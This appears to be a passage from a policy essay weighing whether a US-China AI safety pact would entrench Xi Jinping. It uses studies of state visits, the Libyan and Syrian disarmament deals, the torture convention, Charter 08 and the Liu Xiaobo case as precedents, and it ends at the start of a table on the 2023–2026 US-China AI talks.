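Xi is very different from the leaders for whom these effects were largest. In the appendix to a 2019 draft of *State Visits and Leader Survival*, Malis and Smith work out that a visit helps a leader least when everyone already believes he is strong, because they learn nothing new from it. The finding about human rights reports suggests a larger effect for Xi, since American reports on China are harsh. But Malis and Smith attribute that finding to surprise, and nobody is surprised when an American president meets the leader of the world's second-largest economy.

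The effect would also be small in absolute terms. If Xi's chance of losing power in a given year were 1 percent, even the full estimated effect would lower it by only 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points.

Malis and Smith's study also doesn't fully test the critics' charge, because it measured whether leaders lost office, not whether regimes fell. If Xi handed power to another Party official, that would count as a removal, though the Party would be as entrenched as before. A summit could therefore keep a leader in office longer without making one-party rule harder to end.

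The Party seems to value foreign visitors for reasons other than deterring plotters. *China's Engagement with Former Foreign Leaders* draws on hundreds of cases in which the Party used visits by retired foreign politicians to validate its rule and its policies. A retired prime minister no longer has an intelligence service, so his visit can hardly reveal secret knowledge that the Party is safe, but it does offer approval. For a regime as secure as China's, the prestige of a summit may therefore matter more than its effect on potential plotters, and the estimates of leader survival do not measure prestige separately.

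### Who should sign

If the ceremony is what helps a ruler, the two governments could have officials sign an AI pact rather than the presidents. A president's time is scarcer than an official's, so sending an official would show less confidence in the other leader. Foreign ministers, for example, signed the 1963 test ban treaty in Moscow.

Governments act as if the rank of the official a leader meets matters. The Obama administration gave Aliyev a meeting with the vice president because he had not done enough in return for one with the president. Corda and Casiraghi note that Abiy Ahmed, Ethiopia's prime minister, could have let his ambassador sign a deal with the United Arab Emirates, and they infer that he went himself because he wanted people at home to see it. Cao and Lin, in the journal Foreign Policy Analysis, found that countries whose leaders had weakened courts, term limits or other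 checks on their power between 1998 and 2020 were more likely to receive high-level Chinese visits. The link was stronger for visits by China's president than for visits by its premier.

All of this is evidence about what leaders want, and it doesn't show that a lower-level signature would do less to keep them in power. Malis and Smith's data can't show that either, because they cover meetings with the president, not treaties. A ruler whose foreign minister signed a major agreement in Washington counts the same as one who had no contact with the United States that year. A better test would compare rulers who signed agreements at summits with rulers whose ministers signed similar agreements for them, but none of these studies does that. The case for having officials sign instead of leaders is plausible, but it rests mostly on theory.

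The effect is stronger if the pact comes with benefits for Beijing. Malis and Smith (2019) argue in *A global game of diplomacy* that publicity multiplies the effect of material support, because support discourages opponents more when they know about it. If Washington relaxed its chip export controls as part of a pact, a presidential announcement beside Xi in Beijing would probably help him more than a Commerce Department notice.

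Keeping the presidents away might also weaken the pact. Chinese ministries and AI companies may take limits more seriously if Xi has signed them himself, and the same could be true in Washington. If negotiators think a leader's signature would noticeably improve compliance, it would be a mistake to give that up to avoid a small and uncertain boost to a leader who is already secure.

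## Disarmament deals with Libya and Syria

Libya in 2003 and Syria in 2013 agreed to give up weapons of mass destruction. Neither Muammar Gaddafi nor Bashar al-Assad had to promise anything about how he treated his citizens, which makes these deals closer precedents for an AI survival pact than the Helsinki Accords. Both men have since lost power, and their successors have let inspectors see some of what the two had hidden. The deals are limited precedents for one with China, because Libya and Syria were weak countries and only they had to disarm.

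### What Gaddafi gave up and what he received

On 19 December 2003, after months of secret talks with the United States and Britain, Gaddafi renounced his nuclear and chemical weapons programs. American, British and international inspectors then dismantled them, along with Libya's longest-range missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Libya's Disarmament and Relations with the United States*. Libya had no nuclear weapons, and some of its nuclear equipment was still in crates.

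Gaddafi's rewards came in stages. The United States reopened a diplomatic mission in Tripoli in February 2004 and lifted most of its sanctions that year. Tony Blair visited in March, the first British prime minister to do so since Churchill in 1943, according to the Macau Daily Times. The European Union ended its arms embargo that autumn. In May 2006 the United States restored full diplomatic relations and announced it would take Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Libya* (2010). Libya won a seat on the UN Security Council in 2007. In 2008 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice met Gaddafi in Tripoli and said the United States had no "permanent enemies," according to Newsday's *A look at U.S.-Libya relations*.

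Some of this would probably have happened without the disarmament deal. In 1999 Gaddafi handed over two suspects in the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and the Clinton administration opened secret talks with him, according to Ronald Bruce St. John, who writes on Libyan foreign policy. The United Nations lifted its sanctions in September 2003, three months before the weapons announcement, the Arms Control Association reported. When Rice announced the restoration of relations in 2006, her stated reasons were Libya's renunciation of terrorism and its "excellent cooperation" against terrorists, according to Good Morning America.

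The United States and Britain also helped Gaddafi against his opponents. In March 2004 the CIA, with help from British intelligence, flew Abdel Hakim Belhaj and his pregnant wife from Thailand to Tripoli. Belhaj led an Islamist group that had fought Gaddafi. He spent the next six years in prison and said his jailers tortured him there. The British government apologized to the couple in 2018. Like the forced return of Soviet prisoners after Yalta, the handover directly helped a regime carry out its cruelty. But the disarmament terms did not require it, and inspectors could have removed Gaddafi's centrifuges without it.

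### Fathi Eljahmi

Fathi Eljahmi, a civil engineer and former provincial governor, went to prison in 2002 for a speech in Tripoli in favor of free expression and human rights. The Libyan government freed him in March 2004, when Gaddafi was seeking better relations with Washington. According to UN Watch's *Speaking truth to power*, it did so only after Senator Joe Biden intervened. Eljahmi kept calling for democracy, and security agents arrested him again the same month.

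Human Rights Watch's *Libya political prisoner may face death penalty* (2006) reports that in 2005 he told visiting researchers he faced three charges, including contact with foreign authorities, because he had talked to an American diplomat in Tripoli. The thaw with Washington had made that contact possible, and the police used it against him. He fell into a coma in May 2009, and Libya flew him to Jordan, where he died 15 days later.

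Both the Bush and Obama administrations raised his case at the highest levels. But the Bush administration never made better relations depend on his release, according to The Washington Times (2009). In the month he died, Libya chaired the African Union and sat on the UN Security Council, and one of its diplomats was about to become president of the General Assembly. RealClearWorld's *A Tale of Two Libyans* (2009) called that year a "bonanza" for Gaddafi.

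Eljahmi first went to prison before the deal, so his case is better evidence that the deal failed to protect dissidents than that it made repression worse. Human Rights Watch's *Tripoli Spring* (2009), published the week after he died, found more room for public debate in Libya than before. But the improvement was small. Human Rights Watch reported that the Libyan justice ministry itself counted about 500 people still in prison after serving their sentences or being acquitted.

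### Did the deal keep Gaddafi in power?

Libyans rose against Gaddafi in February 2011, after protesters in Tunisia and Egypt had driven out their presidents. In March the Security Council authorized force to protect civilians, and Western aircraft began bombing Gaddafi's army. Belhaj, by then out of prison, helped lead the rebels who took Tripoli in August. Rebels killed Gaddafi on 20 October.

The deal entrenched Gaddafi only if he would have fallen sooner without it. By 2003 he had ruled for 34 years and had survived the UN sanctions of the 1990s, which were ending anyway. An American invasion might also have removed him. Sarah Pruitt, writing for History.com, places his change of course after the fall of Saddam Hussein, and he may have feared that he was next. But the American army was busy in Iraq, and Washington had been negotiating with him since 1999. Without the deal, he would most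 likely still have been in power when the Arab uprisings began, though with less money and fewer foreign friends.

Those friends did not save Gaddafi, and Hosni Mubarak of Egypt, an American ally for 30 years, fell before he did. If Gaddafi did get stronger, it was because the deal rewarded him with money from trade and weapons sales from European companies. Even that effect is hard to see, because he fought in 2011 mostly with older Soviet equipment.

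The disarmament terms probably made Gaddafi easier to remove, because Western governments could bomb his army with less fear of retaliation. He had kept some mustard gas, including shells that his successors found and declared, but he did not use it in 2011. A nuclear weapon might have deterred NATO from intervening, but nobody knows whether he could have built one by then.

### What other rulers learned

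In 2006 the United States hoped that Libya's rewards would persuade Iran and North Korea to cooperate too. After the bombing of Libya began in 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry described the Libyan deal as a trick to disarm a country before attacking it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for shipping his nuclear equipment to the West.

These statements do not prove that Libya changed either government's mind. North Korea had already tested its first nuclear device in 2006, and both governments had an interest in making disarmament look foolish. But the lesson was a reasonable one to draw, because Gaddafi gave up his programs and within eight years the governments that had rewarded him were helping rebels overthrow him.

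Disarming a dictatorship and freeing its people can therefore be conflicting goals. Western governments had good reasons to protect Libyan civilians, but doing so made it harder to persuade the next dictator to disarm. This should be less of a problem with China, because an AI pact would not restrict its nuclear weapons and would also limit the United States. Chinese leaders might still worry if they thought AI limits would make their armed forces fall behind.

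### Syria gives up 1,300 tons

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. UN Geneva (2025) gives a reported death toll of 1,127, while other estimates run to about 1,400. President Barack Obama, who had called the use of chemical weapons a red line, threatened air strikes. Russia proposed disarming Syria instead, and American and Russian negotiators worked out a plan in three days. The plan appears in the OPCW's *Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013). The OPCW (Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. On 14 September, the day the two governments published their plan, Syria announced that it was joining the treaty.

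Syria had to declare its whole chemical arsenal and let inspectors oversee its destruction by mid-2014. UN Security Council Resolution 2118 made these obligations binding and threatened consequences if Syria did not comply. The agreement was narrow for a practical reason, which Zanders and Trapp explain in *Ridding Syria of Chemical Weapons*: governments can agree on disarmament because their negotiators concentrate more on the weapons than on the aims of the leaders who hold them.

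Assad's opponents wanted more than the removal of his chemical weapons. The National's *Syrian opposition says chemical weapons deal plays into Assad's hands* reports that the Syrian National Coalition, the main opposition body, asked for a ban on using aircraft and ballistic missiles against residential areas. It also quotes a critic who wanted the deal tied to a ceasefire. General Selim Idris, who commanded the Western-backed rebels, supported removing the chemical weapons but told PBS that Assad would remain free to attack Syrians with all his other weapons (Epatko 2013, *Syrian rebel general 'frustrated' with lack of action*). He was right about that, and conventional weapons had already caused most of the war's more than 110,000 deaths.

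Syria declared a stockpile of 1,300 tons of chemicals. Ships removed the last of them in June 2014, and an American vessel neutralized about 600 tons at sea, most of it an ingredient of sarin. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all the declared chemicals that left Syria were destroyed, along with all 27 production facilities that Assad declared.

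### Assad as a necessary partner

The main criticism of the deal was that the world now needed Assad. In September 2013, the Carnegie Endowment (2013) pointed out that the timetable implied he would be around as a partner in an international process until at least mid-2014. A month later, the Los Angeles Times' *Push to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons may extend Assad's rule* called him "an essential partner". Secretary of State John Kerry had just given him qualified praise for cooperating, and Turkey's prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, asked how anyone could praise a man who had killed so many people.

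Reuters' *Syrian rebel leader says Assad moving chemical weapons to Lebanon, Iraq* (2013) reported that Idris called the deal a blow to the uprising. In a passage reprinted in The Week's *Syria's chemical weapons deal*, the columnist Jeffrey Goldberg argued that Assad had gained legitimacy and importance abroad. American intelligence officials largely agreed. They wrote in their 2014 threat assessment, quoted in the Atlantic Council's *US Intelligence Community’s Threat Assessment of Russia*, that Russia's initiative "adds legitimacy to the Syrian regime." James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that February that the agreement had strengthened Assad's position but did not say how, according to NDTV's *Chemical weapons deal strengthened Bashar al-Assad*.

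Critics charged that the deal gave Assad prestige and also made disarmament depend on his government. Someone had to guard the inspectors and the chemicals, and Resolution 2118 gave the Syrian government the main responsibility for the inspectors' safety. By some accounts, as many as seven chemical sites were in areas where rebels operated, so Assad's army might have to drive the rebels out before inspectors could enter. If his government collapsed suddenly, groups linked to al-Qaeda might seize the chemicals. American officials who wanted Assad gone therefore had a reason to want him to last until the following summer.

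This was a drawback of the terms themselves, but probably a small and temporary one. Kerry kept saying that Assad had to leave. The CIA began delivering weapons to the rebels in the same month that Washington agreed to the deal, so the United States was arming Assad's enemies while inspectors depended on his army. The growing strength of jihadists among the rebels had also given American officials another reason to fear his quick exit.

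Andrew Tabler, a Washington analyst who wanted the United States to do more to remove Assad, expected Assad's usefulness to decline as the stockpile shrank. In 2015, with the declared chemicals gone, Assad was losing territory and running short of soldiers. The Russian air force, which intervened that September, and the fighters sent by Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah did far more to keep him in power than his nine months of usefulness to inspectors.

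### What the cancelled strikes were worth

Assad agreed to disarm, and in return the United States did not bomb him. According to Firstpost, the United States had told leaders of the Syrian National Coalition that strikes were imminent, then changed course a week later without informing them. The opposition took the deal as an admission that Assad's government was legitimate, but learning that American help was not coming may have done more harm to its morale.

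How much this helped Assad depends on what the strikes would have done. The Los Angeles Times thought they might have tipped the military balance. Zanders and Trapp thought selective strikes would not have changed the course of the war and would have left Assad able to use chemical weapons again. Kerry had promised that any attack would be "unbelievably small," which supports their view. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) recounts that the United States struck Syria after chemical attacks in 2017 and 2018. Assad survived both times, but by then Russian forces were protecting him. A strike in 2013 might have frightened some of his generals into defecting.

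The United States might not have struck Syria even without the deal. The British Parliament had voted against taking part, and Congress looked likely to refuse as well. If Obama had then backed down, the rebels would have received the same discouraging message, and Assad would have kept 1,300 tons of chemicals. The deal left Assad weaker than he would have been in that case. It probably left him a little safer than a small strike would have, but much less well armed. The deal did much to save him only if the strikes would have become a serious effort to overthrow him, and Obama showed no sign of wanting that.

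The Carnegie Endowment judged that chemical weapons had never mattered much in Assad's war against the rebels, so giving them up did not make him lose the war. Their removal mainly benefited civilians who might otherwise have breathed sarin.

### The weapons Assad kept

Zanders and Trapp predicted that disarmament would prevent another attack like the one on Ghouta. No later chemical attack in Syria killed nearly as many people. But Assad's forces used sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. They also repeatedly dropped chlorine, which has too many civilian uses for a country to give it up altogether.

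Defenders of the deal argue that it took away weapons Assad would have used. The Khan Shaykhun attack supports their argument, although it also proves that he cheated. He used sarin after promising the world that he had none, despite the risk of American missile strikes. If he had still had several hundred tons of sarin's main ingredient, he could have used it far more often.

Inspectors suspected from the start that Assad had not declared everything. Syria amended its original declaration 20 times, and inspectors recorded 26 problems with it, 19 of which were still unresolved in May 2026. In 2020 the OPCW's council gave Assad 90 days to declare what he was hiding, and he did nothing. The OPCW's member states suspended Syria's voting rights the next year. Russia could veto anything stronger in the Security Council.

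This gives some support to Sakharov's warning about closed countries, because a few dozen bombs in a shed are much easier to hide than missile silos. Assad also had little reason to fear that his own people would expose him, since a Syrian chemist who reported a secret depot would have risked his life.

In December 2024 a rebel offensive reached Damascus in less than two weeks, and Assad fled to Moscow. Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah. His fall when these allies were less able to help him is further evidence that they, not the disarmament deal, had kept him in power.

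The new government, led by Ahmed al-Sharaa, invited the inspectors in. Assad had declared 26 sites, but the OPCW now suspects more than 100 others, far more than earlier estimates, according to *OPCW Says More Than 100 Chemical Sites Remain in Syria* (Rozei, 2025). In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of them. The rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Some of the bombs matched those dropped on Khan Shaykhun, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*.

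According to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), Syria destroyed 42 of the bombs in August, the first time since 2014 that inspectors had verified the destruction of declared chemical weapons there. *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (Jeles, 2026) reports that Syria has also handed over about 100,000 documents. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July, according to *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (Euronews, 2026).

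So far these finds are small compared with the 1,300 tons that Assad surrendered. But by late May inspectors had visited only a little over 20 of the suspected sites, and 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a location near Aleppo. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, doubts that his government can ever make a completely accurate declaration. The deal removed most of the chemical weapons that Assad admitted to having, but it took a change of government to begin finding the rest.

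### What inspectors did for citizens

In Libya, the weapons inspectors had no authority over prisons. Eljahmi's outside visitors came from Human Rights Watch. Gaddafi's government let them in while it was trying to improve its reputation, so better relations may have helped them get access. But they could only ask for Eljahmi's release.

A team of UN investigators began work in Syria on 19 August 2013, but their presence did not prevent the Ghouta attack two days later, a few miles away. The team interviewed survivors and doctors, took samples and established that the weapon was sarin, but its mandate did not allow it to say who was responsible. OPCW inspectors could not name the attackers until 2018, when the member states voted to let them. The inspectors also pass evidence to a UN body that prepares cases for prosecutors.

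Survivors of chemical attacks therefore had somewhere to take a complaint, much as Soviet families had the Moscow Helsinki Group, but the convention did not cover the homes that Assad's air force destroyed with ordinary explosives. Inspectors under an AI treaty would probably have a similarly narrow job. They might investigate a hidden data center but not the arrest of the engineer who revealed it.

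The evidence did not protect anyone while Assad ruled. Al-Bab's *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects as Russia mocks renewed investigation efforts* (2026) says there was little or no prospect of justice before he fell, but the new government has since detained 18 people. Katoub was a doctor in besieged Ghouta and one of the main witnesses to the 2013 attack. Ammon News' *Assad’s Chemical Weapons Remnants Threaten Civilians at Over 100 Sites in Syria* reports that in his delegation's office in The Hague, a page with some of the victims' names now hangs where Assad's portrait used to be.

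## Rights promises by dictatorships: the torture convention and Charter 08

Adding a rights clause would make an AI survival pact more like the Helsinki Final Act, but dictatorships often sign human rights promises and then break them with few consequences. China has made several such promises. In 2009 a Chinese court sentenced the writer Liu Xiaobo to eleven years in prison, partly over Charter 08, a document that cited one of them.

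### Which dictatorships join the torture convention

The UN Convention Against Torture, in force since 1987, requires governments to make torture a crime, compensate its victims, and prosecute or extradite torturers they find on their territory. A committee of ten experts reviews each government's reports. It can consider a complaint from a victim or another government only if the accused government has separately agreed.

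In *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, Vreeland (2008) asked why dictatorships that torture are more likely to join the torture convention than those that don't. His data cover 119 dictatorships from 1985 to 1996. Forty-six signed the convention and 38 ratified it, but only five accepted both kinds of complaint. By one measure, no dictatorship free of torture ratified, while those with occasional torture ratified at a rate of 3.4 percent a year and those with frequent torture at 5.8 percent.

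Vreeland thinks political parties explain this pattern. In a closed one-party state, people expect to be punished for dissent, so few try it and the police have fewer people to torture. A dictator who allows other parties faces more critics, and some go further than he will tolerate. The parties also press him for concessions, and joining the convention is an easy one. Multiparty dictatorships signed at two to three times the rate of other dictatorships. They were also about twice as likely to start torturing heavily in a given year (14% against 7%). Once Vreeland accounted for parties and other differences between countries, the amount of torture no longer predicted which dictatorships signed.

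China doesn't fit this account. It has no legal opposition, yet it ratified the convention in 1988, a year after the Soviet Union. After adjusting for parties and other differences, Vreeland found that communist governments signed at more than twice the rate of other dictatorships, but the result fell just short of statistical significance. He found no clear difference in ratification.

### Signing as a show of strength

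Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011) argue in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* that some dictators sign because everyone knows they will break the promise.

A ruler who joins the convention and goes on torturing takes a personal risk, because other countries may arrest him once he has lost power. Augusto Pinochet, the Chilean dictator, ratified it in 1988. Ten years later, when he was no longer president, British police arrested him in London on a Spanish warrant, and the convention became the main legal ground for extraditing him. (The British government eventually sent him home because of his health.)

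Suppose two dictators face growing protests. One would retire abroad if things got bad enough, and the other intends to stay whatever happens. The torture convention threatens the first dictator's retirement, so he has a good reason not to sign. The second loses little by signing, and when he does, his opponents learn that he won't leave, and some of them give up.

If this is right, rulers who sign should last longer. Hollyer and Rosendorff compared 129 authoritarian regimes from 1985 to 1996 and found that those that signed had about half the risk of losing power. When they left out rulers who had inherited a predecessor's signature, the risk was about two-thirds lower. *Do Human Rights Agreements Prolong the Tenure of Autocratic Ratifiers?* (Hollyer and Rosendorff, 2012) extends the comparison to twenty human rights treaties and related commitments. Its model predicts that 15 in 100 autocrats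 who have ratified none will lose office in their fifth year, compared with 9 in 100 of those who have ratified half.

They caution that this does not prove the treaties keep anyone in power. Tough rulers may be more likely to sign and more likely to survive anyway. The same problem makes the effect of presidential visits hard to measure. The result for ratifying the torture convention, as opposed to signing it, was similar in size but not statistically significant. One of their examples, Siaka Stevens of Sierra Leone, fits poorly because he signed in 1985 and retired the same year, although his handpicked successor stayed in power until a coup in 1992.

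Even if the theory is correct, it has little bearing on a Helsinki-style rights clause, because the signal depends on the threat of personal punishment and the Helsinki Final Act carried no criminal penalties. A clause that exposed Chinese officials to prosecution abroad could send such a signal, but it would also give them another reason to hold on to power.

### Empty promises and the people who use them

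Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, studied 153 countries, including democracies, from 1976 to 1999. They scored each government's use of murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment on a five-point scale, based mainly on US State Department reports. They compared these scores with the number of the six main UN human rights treaties each government had ratified.

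Governments that had ratified more treaties were somewhat more repressive, even after adjusting for wealth, population, democracy, trade and past repression. Guatemala had ratified all six treaties by 1992, and its abuses became extreme in 1994 and 1995. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui suspect that governments can use ratification to look respectable and make further pressure harder to justify. But the link between ratification and repression was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for differences between years. These results are fairly good evidence that ratification did little to stop repression, and much weaker evidence that it made repression worse.

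Their other main finding, a more hopeful one, was that governments treated people better where citizens belonged to more international nongovernmental organizations. They propose an explanation like Thomas's account of Helsinki, in which activists take a promise the government didn't mean and use it against the government. But a government that lets its citizens join foreign organizations is probably less repressive to begin with, and controlling for democracy may not fully remove that difference. If the explanation is right, such promises are less likely to improve rights in China, where foreign nongovernmental organizations have had to register with the police since 2017.

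Beth Simmons, a political scientist then at Harvard, made the best-known case for the treaties in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), comparing countries that joined a treaty with those that did not. According to Hollyer and Rosendorff's summary of the book, she found small but statistically significant improvements in countries that were moving toward democracy, where citizens already had some room to organize, go to court and demand more from their rulers. The improvements did not extend to established autocracies.

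These results fit together reasonably well. A treaty can help people who are already able to use it, and a stable dictatorship makes sure few people are. By one count that Hollyer and Rosendorff cite, 83 percent of the torture convention's members violated some part of it in an average year.

### Does a promise buy a better image?

Critics of a pact might worry that a rights clause would improve Beijing's image abroad without helping Chinese citizens. Nielsen and Simmons, in *Rewards for Ratification* (2015), tested whether governments gain anything by ratifying human rights treaties. They looked at Western aid to 120 developing countries from 1986 to 2010 and found no reliable increase after ratification. Ratifying the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which covers free speech, fair trials and arbitrary detention, raised the chance of a trade agreement with a given partner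 by 2.5 percentage points over the following six years, but trade did not grow.

They also searched for praise in 34,335 European Union press releases and 3,625 State Department briefings, and checked whether Amnesty International became less critical. Overall, they found almost no evidence of financial or reputational rewards. Richard Nielsen told MIT News that he thinks rulers sign mostly for domestic reasons, to "appease nascent opposition without giving away the throne."

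China, by contrast, was rewarded in 1998 for promising to sign the covenant. That March, Beijing announced that it would sign, and the Clinton administration decided not to sponsor a resolution criticizing China at the UN Commission on Human Rights. Nielsen and Simmons would not have counted this reward, because they studied ratifications and China has never ratified the covenant.

The public may also be easier to impress than diplomats. In a 2021 survey experiment, 3,378 Americans read a description of an imaginary authoritarian country in the Middle East. Those who read that it was carrying out a reform, for example in education or women's rights, rated it almost ten points higher on a 100-point scale than those who read of no reform. A second experiment with 2,204 people found that reforms also made Americans more supportive of trade with the country and slightly less willing to punish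 it. When participants also read that observers doubted the reforms because of the country's human rights record, the benefits shrank, but participants still viewed the country more favorably than one with no reforms.

A third experiment, in 2023, is the most relevant to an AI pact. It compared domestic political reforms, such as better elections, with help on global problems, such as tackling climate change or sharing science. Domestic reforms raised support for a government by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale, and help on global problems raised it by 0.44. If an AI pact works like a climate commitment, Beijing would get most of the goodwill without any rights clause, so leaving the clause out would do little to deny it prestige. However, none of the experiments tested treaties, and they measured opinion moments after people read a paragraph, so the effects may not last.

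### Charter 08

China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights on 5 October 1998 but has still not ratified it 28 years later. A government that has only signed a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose but is not bound by its detailed terms. China did ratify a companion covenant on economic and social rights in 2001, and in 2004 it added a line to its constitution saying that the state respects and protects human rights.

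In December 2008 a group of Chinese citizens published Charter 08, modeled on Czechoslovakia's Charter 77. The charter noted that China had signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights ten years earlier and that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights was sixty years old. Its 303 original signers included lawyers, writers and Bao Tong, once a senior aide to the Party's general secretary. More than 10,000 people eventually added their names, mostly online.

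Charter 08 asked for much more than its model, Charter 77. Charter 77 said it was not setting up a political opposition and asked for a dialogue with the government about its own laws. Charter 08 made nineteen proposals, including an independent judiciary, free elections and an end to one-party rule. These demands gave prosecutors an easier case, but the milder approach had not protected the Czechoslovak signatories either. In 1979, a Prague court sentenced Václav Havel to four and a half years in prison.

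Police took Liu Xiaobo from his home on 8 December 2008, two days before the planned publication of Charter 08. Liu, a literary critic who had helped to draft the charter, had already been imprisoned for his part in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. On 25 December 2009 a Beijing court convicted him of "inciting subversion of state power," citing the charter and six of his essays. Police questioned many other signers, but Liu received by far the harshest punishment for the charter itself.

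The United States and the European Union called for his release, and Western diplomats who tried to attend the trial had to wait outside. In January 2010 Havel, by then a former president, took a letter of protest to the Chinese embassy in Prague, but nobody opened the door. Liu won the Nobel Peace Prize that October, and at the ceremony in Oslo the committee placed his medal and diploma on an empty chair.

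Beijing retaliated against Norway for Liu Xiaobo's Nobel Peace Prize by freezing trade talks and restricting imports of Norwegian salmon, although the Norwegian government does not choose the winner. Relations returned to normal only in December 2016, when Norway promised not to support actions that undermined China's "core interests." Western governments took no comparable measures against China for imprisoning Liu. He died of liver cancer on 13 July 2017, under guard in a hospital in Shenyang, after Beijing had refused American and German requests to let him seek treatment abroad.

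By then the government had also targeted the lawyers who defended people like him. Starting on 9 July 2015, police detained or questioned about 300 rights lawyers and activists. Zhou Shifeng, who ran a Beijing law firm known for such cases, was sentenced to seven years in prison for subversion. Another lawyer, Xie Yang, said interrogators had beaten him and kept him from sleeping. He later denied this at a trial that his supporters considered staged. China had been a party to the torture convention for almost three decades. In 2023 a court sentenced Xu Zhiyong, a legal scholar who had campaigned for officials to obey China's constitution, to fourteen years in prison.

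### China and the Soviet bloc compared

In its first few years, Charter 08 did not fare much worse than the Helsinki groups. The KGB destroyed the Moscow group within six years, and Czechoslovakia's rulers still looked secure eight years after Charter 77. But Havel was president thirteen years after Charter 77, whereas thirteen years after Charter 08, Liu was dead and the Party was as strong as ever. Several differences between China and the Soviet bloc might explain these outcomes.

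The difference in legal commitments probably isn't the explanation. Czechoslovakia had ratified the covenant that China only signed, but the Soviet Union had ratified it too and still imprisoned Yuri Orlov.

The UN Human Rights Council has held meetings to review China's record every few years since February 2009, two months after Liu's arrest. But each government has only a minute or two to speak, many of the speakers are friendly to Beijing, and nothing Beijing wants depends on the outcome. In September 2013 police stopped the activist Cao Shunli at the Beijing airport as she was leaving for Geneva to attend a human rights training course before the next review. She fell seriously ill in detention and died the following March. Marchenko's death in 1986 had embarrassed a Soviet government that was trying to impress the West, but Cao's death had no visible effect. Better review meetings might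 have helped a little, but the Belgrade meeting of 1977–78 had also achieved almost nothing.

Foreign leverage looks more important, and China's history provides some evidence. During the 1990s, the Jackson-Vanik amendment made China's normal access to the American market depend on a yearly waiver, which Congress argued over every summer. Beijing signed the economic covenant in October 1997, during President Jiang Zemin's visit to the United States. It freed the dissident Wei Jingsheng two weeks after the visit, and Wang Dan, a leader of the 1989 protests, two months before President Clinton came to China in 1998. Congress voted in 2000 to make the trade access permanent. Beijing made fewer such gestures afterward and never made one for Liu.

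These were small concessions. Wei and Wang had to go into exile, and the laws used to convict dissidents stayed in force or returned under new names. Still, the comparison is useful because it covers the same country under the same party. But China was also growing richer, and more time had passed since Tiananmen, so it isn't a clean test.

Gorbachev needed Western credit, technology and arms control to relieve a failing economy. When Charter 08 appeared, by contrast, Western economies were in crisis and China had just become the largest foreign holder of US government debt. In February 2009, on her way to Beijing, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said that pressing China on human rights "can't interfere" with work on the economic crisis, climate change and security. China depended on Western customers too, but Western governments were no longer willing to use that as leverage. Under an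 AI pact, a government that needs Beijing's help to prevent a catastrophe will likewise be reluctant to annoy it by raising a prisoner's case.

Czechoslovakia's leaders also relied on a foreign government to stay in power, unlike China's. The Soviet Union had installed them after its 1968 invasion, and they fell soon after it stopped protecting them. The Chinese Communist Party came to power by winning a civil war, and it controls its own army.

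The two governments also censored the charters differently. In January 1977 the Czechoslovak party newspaper attacked the people who wrote Charter 77 at length, and the government summoned actors and singers to a televised rally against them. The whole country learned from the campaign that the charter existed, and people could hear the text on foreign radio. Chinese state media hardly mentioned Charter 08, and censors removed it from websites and search results. Chinese censors have much better automated tools today. Charter 77 gathered about 1,900 signatures from a population of 15 million, roughly fifteen times as many per person as Charter 08, even though Charter 08 was easier to sign because people could do it online.

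Censorship probably explains why so few Chinese people heard of Charter 08, but it doesn't explain as well why the government ignored foreigners who had. The best explanation for that is that Beijing needed little that foreign governments were willing to withhold, and had no foreign protector who could abandon it. But three countries that differ in so many ways cannot settle the question, and Gorbachev may have mattered more than any of these factors. If a harder leader had taken over in Moscow in 1985, Charter 77 might now look much like Charter 08.

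### What a rights clause would add to a pact

China has already promised not to torture people, and its constitution guarantees free speech. Repeating those promises in an AI agreement would give Chinese dissidents another text to quote, but it would also let Chinese diplomats cite another signed commitment when foreigners complained.

A rights clause would do more if China faced a penalty for breaking it, but an AI survival pact is a poor way to impose one. If the United States threatened to leave the pact because China had jailed another dissident like Liu Xiaobo, Beijing would probably not believe the threat. If the pact made a catastrophe less likely, leaving it would endanger Americans as much as Chinese. Western governments could bargain more freely at Helsinki because many of their officials, including Kissinger, thought the conference was worth little.

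Washington could more safely withhold something outside the pact, such as a state visit or a trade concession. The releases of the 1990s suggest that this can free individual prisoners, but it would be unlikely to change how China is governed. Beijing might also refuse the bargain, as the Soviet Union did when it rejected the 1972 trade agreement.

A narrower clause might be easier to enforce. The two governments could promise not to punish anyone who reports a violation of the AI limits to the other side or to inspectors. If China then arrested an engineer for reporting one, Washington would have reason to suspect that China was hiding a violation. It could demand an inspection without threatening to leave the pact.

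## The US-China AI talks, 2023 to 2026

Between November 2023 and November 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI, to warn each other about serious incidents, and to keep humans involved in some military decisions. They do not yet have an AI survival pact, and none of these agreements limits how powerful an AI system either country may build. Only the first agreement below, which 28 countries adopted together, mentions human rights.

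| Occasion | Who agreed | Public record | Human rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union | One agreed declaration, not binding | General language |
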